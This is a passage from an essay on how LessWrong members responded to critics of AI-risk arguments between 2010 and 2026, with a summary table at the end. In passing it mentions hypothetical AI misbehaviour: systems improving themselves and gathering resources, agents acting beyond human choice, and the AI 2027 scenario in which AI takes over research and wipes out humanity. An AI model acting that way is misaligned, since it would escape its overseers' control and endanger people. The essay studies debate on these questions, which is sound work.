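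Around 2017, members of the team redesigning LessWrong interviewed several respected contributors from earlier years. Most had spent months reading the Sequences on the site before posting anything, which the team took as a sign that reading them from start to finish does some good. One team member who had read them described a gut-level change and said that most online debates now looked like people repeating elementary mistakes. Another suggested a simpler explanation, that patient or self-disciplined people are more likely both to finish the essays and to write good posts. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, because the team spoke to people who had stayed and done well.

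Later surveys are harder to compare with the 2011 survey. Responses peaked at 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 61 in 2020. *2022 Survey Results* reports 186 responses, and 74 percent of the 176 people who said whether they had taken an earlier LessWrong survey had not. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, reported 558 responses after advertising the survey in different places to test how many people each place brought in. A shift in the average view of AI between surveys could therefore reflect who saw the advertisements. The site could learn more by asking new members to estimate AI risk when they open an account, then asking them again a year later, whether or not they had read the Sequences or stayed on the forum.

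## How outside critics of AI-risk arguments were answered, 2010 to 2026

LessWrong has many written exchanges, going back to 2010, that show what happens when an individual critic questions people who know the material well, which surveys of members can't show. For each exchange, it helps to know what the critic asked, what they had read, whether they were given an argument or told to read something, and what changed afterwards.

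### Kruel asks for evidence

Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had given money to SIAI but wasn't sure he should believe it. In his August 2010 post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, he asked its supporters how they knew what they claimed to know. He revised the post the following January, so some replies quote statements that are no longer in it.

Kruel could follow much of the reasoning on the site but couldn't tell whether it had a firm basis. It seemed to him that uncertain estimates rested on other uncertain estimates, and he wanted to see the data. He said he couldn't judge several claims, including that superhuman AI was possible, that it would develop quickly rather than over centuries, and that SIAI was the right institution to deal with it. He also asked why no outsiders had reviewed the argument, and why people like Robin Hanson, the novelist Vernor Vinge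 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky weren't using all their influence to warn the public.

How much he had read is less clear. He said he had read a lot without coming across any evidence, and later that he already knew the arguments, but he hadn't worked through the Sequences.

Yudkowsky was preparing for the Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, so he answered point by point in a hurry and asked other members to find the links. He referred Kruel six times to his 2008 debate with Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. He also recommended the essays on quantum mechanics, because Kruel had used the many-worlds interpretation as an example of a conclusion too speculative to build on. Yudkowsky wrote that the essays would show him that many-worlds was "nailed down with shocking solidity".

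Eliezer Yudkowsky told Kruel, "You have a sense of inferential distance," and said that it wouldn't go away until Kruel had read the arguments for each point. He was telling a listener about the distance directly, although in 2007 he had warned speakers not even to hint at it.

The debate with Hanson was an odd choice for settling the matter, since neither debater persuaded the other and a reader could easily come away agreeing with Hanson. To Yudkowsky's credit, it would have introduced Kruel to a well-informed opponent.

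Yudkowsky's reply also addressed Kruel's objection that it seemed unreasonable to put all his eggs in one basket. He argued that donors should discount each charity's promised benefits by the chance that its claims are false, then give everything to whichever charity does the most expected good per dollar. If $100 does ten units of good at one charity and six at another, splitting the money equally does eight. The exception is a donation large enough to use up the best opportunities. Kruel replied that he understood this perfectly well but wanted to know how anyone had arrived at the probabilities.

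Kruel gave the example of someone who says a particle collider has a 75 percent chance of destroying the world. He would ask how they had calculated the figure and what independent experts thought of it. He wouldn't be satisfied if they replied by asking whether he had better data. One member objected that nobody can test by experiment whether the world would be destroyed, so the evidence would have to include sound reasoning from known physics. That is a fair answer to a demand for experiments, but it doesn't explain how to get a probability from the reasoning.

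### What the other members told him

One member asked whether there was more to the post than "I can't be bothered to read the Sequences" and a wish for someone to justify everything in a few paragraphs. Others objected that an organisation asking for donations has to explain itself at several levels of detail, and that anyone who wants to change the world should expect to repeat themselves a lot.

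Several people did give Kruel direct answers. One asked what he would accept as evidence that machines could surpass people, and offered examples, including the chess program Rybka. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 3265, while Garry Kasparov's had peaked at 2851, so Rybka should score about 92 percent of the available points against Kasparov at his best. Kruel said this was much closer to what he wanted than anything he had received before, but he didn't think skill at chess showed that a program could endanger humanity. AI progress since then is far better evidence on whether machines can surpass people than anything available in 2010.

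Someone else in the open discussion raised a useful objection. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine, can improve its own code and so run faster. The improved version can then use the time it saves to improve itself again, but in practice the gains soon run out. A second member replied that a compiler's output must do exactly what the original program does, while an AI redesigning itself would not have that limit. This exchange addressed the step Kruel doubted, and nobody had to finish a reading list to take part.

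Another member wrote a long, careful reply to each of Kruel's points, then learned from the comments that Kruel hadn't read the Sequences. The member downvoted Kruel's post and reported feeling "kind of stupid" for having written so much. The reply was still just as good, and other people might read it, but the member had apparently assumed that a critic deserves a full reply only after doing the reading.

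Yudkowsky similarly said he first needed to know whether Kruel had done the reading and found it unconvincing, or hadn't done it. He also wanted critics to choose one point and show where the existing argument failed, which is reasonable advice. Less reasonably, he suggested that if Kruel knew the material and still couldn't see that the many-worlds interpretation was obviously true, the real question might be what someone without enough general intelligence to follow the arguments should believe. One member replied that a reader who didn't know the physics couldn't tell if Yudkowsky had made his claims up. Another found the essays persuasive but didn't think withholding judgement showed a lack of intelligence.

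Yudkowsky's tone changed when he realised that Kruel was a donor who promoted SIAI all over the web. He apologised, writing that he had "misclassified" Kruel completely. He explained that he had taken Kruel for someone who was looking for an excuse not to help and would find another if answered. The apology was decent, but it also shows how much the first reply had depended on a guess about Kruel's motives, when his questions would have been the same if he had never given SIAI any money.

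The exchange in the previous section about whether SIAI's case was a chain or a web of arguments also comes from this discussion. After someone put Kruel's complaint to him more precisely, Yudkowsky could evidently answer it briefly without assigning any reading.

Kruel didn't always make it easy for people to help him. He admitted that he sometimes rearranged other people's technical terms to sound clever, to see whether they could explain themselves, and someone asked whether he was a troll. He also passed on an academic's claim that Yudkowsky had never written a computer program. Others pointed out that this was false, and he added a warning to his comment.

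Kruel left his conclusions unchanged when he revised the post. He had said during the dispute that he might write to experts himself, and in 2011 he began publishing their answers to a list of questions about AI risk. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told him that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 and that AI was his number one risk for this century. The reply from Legg, himself a prominent researcher, partly answered Kruel's question about why such researchers weren't worried.

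### multifoliaterose and the missing context

Kruel's post encouraged a graduate student in pure mathematics, who used the name multifoliaterose, to publish his own criticism that month. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he argued that SIAI was putting people off the subject of existential risk. Yudkowsky had said, for example, that he didn't know of anyone else who could take over his project if a meteorite hit him. multifoliaterose thought that smart people who heard claims like this would dismiss Yudkowsky, and existential risk along with him. He therefore believed that donating to SIAI did more harm than good, and suggested that donors withhold their money until its staff were more careful.

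The posts by multifoliaterose quote a range of LessWrong essays, so he plainly knew the site's ideas. Most people replied with arguments. Carl Shulman of SIAI thought the organization's effect on the reputation of existential risk was positive overall. A member who had read much of the Sequences said the criticism was, if anything, an understatement. But in a later discussion, readers voted down one of multifoliaterose's replies until the site hid it.

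In that discussion Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, conceded that SIAI looked like a bad charity from the outside. He argued that the Sequences were several hundred posts' worth of evidence that its strategy wasn't as crazy as it sounded. multifoliaterose agreed that the Sequences showed SIAI had some very able people, but didn't see how they showed that its approach was the best way to reduce existential risk. The distinction is useful because good essays about reasoning can raise a reader's opinion of the author without supporting the author's plans.

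By October he had reconsidered a good deal. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* lists eight mistakes he had made, such as starting his criticism during the Singularity Summit, when SIAI's staff had no time to respond. Long conversations with Shulman had shown him that he had "crucial misconceptions" about what SIAI did. He hadn't known about some of its activities, which he now thought were valuable.

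The background he had been missing concerned an organisation's work, and he learned it by talking to someone who knew. He also realised that his own readers lacked background, so he too had underestimated the inferential distance. When he called SIAI insufficiently transparent, he was assuming, as GiveWell did, that a charity probably achieves little until there is good evidence otherwise. Many readers didn't share this assumption and thought he was singling SIAI out. When he said that certain health charities in poor countries were a better choice than SIAI, they concluded that he cared more about foreign aid than about human extinction. He thought that supporting GiveWell's recommendations would reduce existential risk in the long run, but he hadn't explained why.

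In February 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to his first post, saying it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI. He still considered his concerns legitimate, but thought them less important than he had at the time and said they no longer applied to MIRI. In another comment, he recalled that people had repeatedly taken him to be smugly asserting moral superiority when he was trying to tell them about something that would make them happier. He hadn't known that they had legitimate reasons for reading him that way.

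### Goertzel and Baez, who knew the arguments

Ben Goertzel was a harder critic to answer with a reading list, because he built AI systems for a living and had been SIAI's director of research. In October 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" on his blog. The "scary idea" was that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried serious risks but rejected the claim that disaster was highly likely.

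Goertzel complained that SIAI had never set out a rigorous argument for its view of AI risk, so he had to reconstruct one. In his version, most possible minds would not be friendly to people, human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong, and an AI that reached a certain level could improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it. He made the familiar objection that engineers don't choose a mind at random. He also argued that human values have survived a great deal of change, and that researchers would learn much from systems with the abilities of a small child long before they built anything dangerous.

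When Kruel quoted Goertzel in the discussion under his own post, someone replied that most toddlers can't program a computer but many teenagers can, and that a machine toddler is a step towards a machine teenager. The same person cited a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which argues that systems with open-ended goals will tend to improve themselves and gather resources. This was a sensible reading assignment, since it was one paper about the disputed step.

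Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down in one place was harder to answer because it was largely true. A few days later Kruel posted a list of what he would like SIAI to publish. SIAI did produce more formal papers over the next few years, though Salamon and Shulman were already working on academic publications. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser of SIAI published a long written dialogue with Goertzel. In 2015 Goertzel wrote a journal article about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the book edition of the Sequences. He remained unconvinced that disaster was likely, which counts against the view that doing the reading settles the question.

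John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, had started a project to help scientists deal with environmental problems, and in 2011 he interviewed Yudkowsky on his blog. Kruel asked Baez whether he would take the time to read the Sequences and SIAI's publications if someone told him that doing so would convince him AI mattered much more than climate change. Baez answered that he had read most of them. He had been interested in AI and the possibility of a singularity, a sudden leap beyond human intelligence, since about 1980.

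Kruel concluded that either there was no strong case for AI risk, or Baez, a world-class mathematician, had failed to understand it in thirty years. Someone replied that understanding of the singularity doesn't always increase with intelligence. Both overlooked the possibility that Baez understood the argument but gave one step a low probability, or that he accepted the whole argument but thought he had more to contribute on the environment.

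In the same conversation, Kruel said that SIAI didn't disclose how it spent its money. Another member replied in a single comment that American charities have to report this on a tax form that anyone can download, and gave some of the figures.

### Karnofsky's critique and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky had much more influence over donors than any of these critics. In May 2012, a little over a year after he interviewed SIAI's staff for GiveWell, he explained on LessWrong why he wouldn't recommend donating to it. He believed he had read the vast majority of the Sequences, including the debate with Hanson. He had enjoyed them but thought they had little to do with his objections, so telling him to read them was not a possible reply.

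Holden Karnofsky objected to SIAI's plan to work out what a friendly AI should want. He thought a theory of friendliness might make people dangerously confident, because even a small mistake in the goal given to a very powerful system could have terrible results. He also thought SIAI's picture of the future required too many specific things to be true at once, and he saw few signs that the organisation was unusually competent.

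His best-known objection was that SIAI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but only shows the result to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, can suggest a route without driving the car. Karnofsky argued that if developers could build very capable tools first, they could get most of the benefits of AI, and perhaps help with making agents safe, without the danger SIAI described.

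Karnofsky knew what defenders meant by "capability" and was arguing that developers might be able to choose which kind of system to build. Defenders could easily mistake this argument for the newcomer's misunderstanding at step 1 of the earlier seven-step example.

The critique became one of the most highly voted posts on LessWrong. Yudkowsky replied in June and gave thanks for the detailed, well-meant criticism. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because people can easily say what they want from a route. When a plan has far-reaching effects, he wrote, people may not be able to see what would go wrong, so the system would already need information about which effects they care about. Anyone building such a tool would still have to solve much of the friendliness problem. He also denied that SIAI had missed an obvious solution, because the many other people who had thought about the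 subject mostly had different favourite solutions.

In July Muehlhauser answered the criticisms of SIAI. He accepted many of them, at least as descriptions of its past, and listed improvements, several of which had begun before Karnofsky wrote. Both replies ran to thousands of words and addressed Karnofsky's points in his own terms, whereas Kruel, two years earlier, had received a hurried comment and a request that someone else find the links.

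Several things could explain why Karnofsky got a better answer. He had done the reading and made specific objections, he ran an organisation whose approval was worth a lot of money, and SIAI had new management by then. Because all of these changed at once, the comparison can't show that the reading made the difference.

In 2016 Karnofsky explained that he had come to see AI risk as a much more serious problem, although he still stood by parts of his earlier criticism. He had talked at length with AI researchers and people worried about the risk, and had not found the strong counterarguments he had expected the experts to have. Progress in machine learning had also made advanced AI seem closer. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite serious reservations about its research, and made a larger grant in 2017.

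The Sequences can hardly explain his change of mind, since he had read most of them before he wrote the critique. He had spent years investigating the subject, with paid staff and access to leading researchers. Few critics can do that, so his case doesn't tell us how others would respond to more reading.

By 2017 he was receiving outside criticism himself. He wrote that the most useful feedback on his organisation's work tended to come from people with a lot of context, who often knew the staff. Questions from others, he said, were often reasonable but familiar, seemed unreasonable, or were hard to understand. He acknowledged that the outsiders might still be right, and that his failure to learn from them might be his own fault. Any organisation that has long studied one subject is likely to have trouble learning from outsiders, whether or not it has a canon of essays.

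### Thorstad and the academic literature

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, bases his criticism on close reading of the texts he disputes. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, he questions whether self-improving AI systems would produce a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence, and responds in detail to the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who argue that they would. He has also worked through Carlsmith's six-premise report on his blog.

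Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find. By one well-known estimate, improving computer chips at the same rate now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts also tends to be held up by its slowest part. Finally, performance at tasks such as chess has improved roughly in a straight line while computing power has grown exponentially, which suggests that each gain in ability takes far more resources than the last.

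In another paper, "High risk, low reward", he grants the pessimists a high level of risk and asks what follows. In his simplest model, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and every century that humanity survives is worth *v*. Someone then reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. This raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*. Having survived it, humanity can expect 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one, which are worth *v*/*r*. The value of the reduction is therefore:

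(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*

In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't support the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically important.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Many people who worry about AI think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives, perhaps because a well-designed AI would prevent later disasters. Thorstad discusses this possibility and doubts there is enough evidence for it. He and his opponents can see exactly which assumption they disagree about, so nobody needs to tell either side to read more.

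Some of the best answers to critics like Thorstad don't name them. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examined how much software improves when research effort doubles. If it becomes more than twice as good, automated research could speed itself up even though ideas are getting harder to find. They thought the available estimates, though very uncertain, made this quite possible. Thorstad's argument concerns the same quantity, so better measurements could settle part of the dispute, though neither side seems to have persuaded the other.

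### Two exchanges from 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its endings, wipe out humanity. A physicist who writes as titotal, and is generally sceptical of AI doom, read the supporting documents and the code. His critique in June attacked the forecasts of when superhuman AI programmers would arrive.

Part of the model assumed that the length of the tasks an AI can complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and the total for infinitely many doublings is 5/(1 − 0.9), or fifty months. So the curve reaches infinity after about four years, however short the tasks are at the start. titotal argued that the model's results depended mostly on this assumption, and that the evidence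 for it was weak.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied within days. He accepted some of the errors titotal had found and promised corrections, but defended the idea that progress could speed up in this way. At the end of the year the group published a new forecasting model. Other people had also criticised the old one, so the change can't be credited to titotal alone. But his objection was answered on its merits, and it was easy to check because the group had published its code.

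Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader objection in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", also from April 2025. They argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions are slow to adopt new inventions. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in an essay that people were already adopting AI much faster than the comparison with electricity implied, and that systems able to do research themselves would not behave like earlier technologies.

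In November, members of the two groups published a joint list of points they agreed on: present AI is a normal technology in the relevant sense, an AI able to do everything people can do would not be one if it arrived soon, and nobody has yet solved the alignment problem. They disagreed mainly about whether such an AI is likely to arrive soon. As in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, discussion did much more to identify the disagreement than to reduce it.

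### What is missing from the record

These few cases are well known because the critics were persistent, prominent or unusually good at writing. People who were told to read the Sequences and never came back left at most one comment, and people who decided not to post after seeing others get that answer left no record. There may be far more of these people than critics who stayed. Since 2023, LessWrong's moderators have also rejected some newcomers' first posts, so even critics who do write may never get a public reply.

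The later critics also published in places such as academic journals, where replying with a link to a reading list would have looked absurd. So the better replies of recent years don't prove that an unknown person who posted Kruel's questions on LessWrong today would get better answers than he did.

| Critic | What they asked | What they had read | Main reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
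| Kruel, 2010 | What evidence supports SIAI's claims? | Some posts, but not the Sequences as a whole | Reading assignment from Yudkowsky, arguments from others | Yudkowsky apologised; Kruel questioned experts himself |
| multifoliaterose, 2010 | Is SIAI damaging its own cause? | Many LessWrong essays | Argument and private conversation | He withdrew part of the criticism |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Where is the rigorous case that disaster is likely? | SIAI's work from the inside, later the 2015 book | Argument, then a published dialogue | He remained unconvinced |
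| Baez, 2011 | Should AI come before the environment? | Most of the material | Brief comments | He kept his priorities |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Why not build tools instead of agents? | Nearly all the Sequences | Two long arguments | He came to take AI risk much more seriously by 2016 |
| Thorstad, 2020s | Will self-improving AI really accelerate? | The main philosophical texts | Argument, often indirect | Neither side has moved much |
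| titotal, 2025 | Is the *AI 2027* forecast sound? | The documents and code | Argument | The forecasters accepted some errors |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Will AI behave like earlier technologies? | The case for rapid change | Argument | A joint list of agreements |
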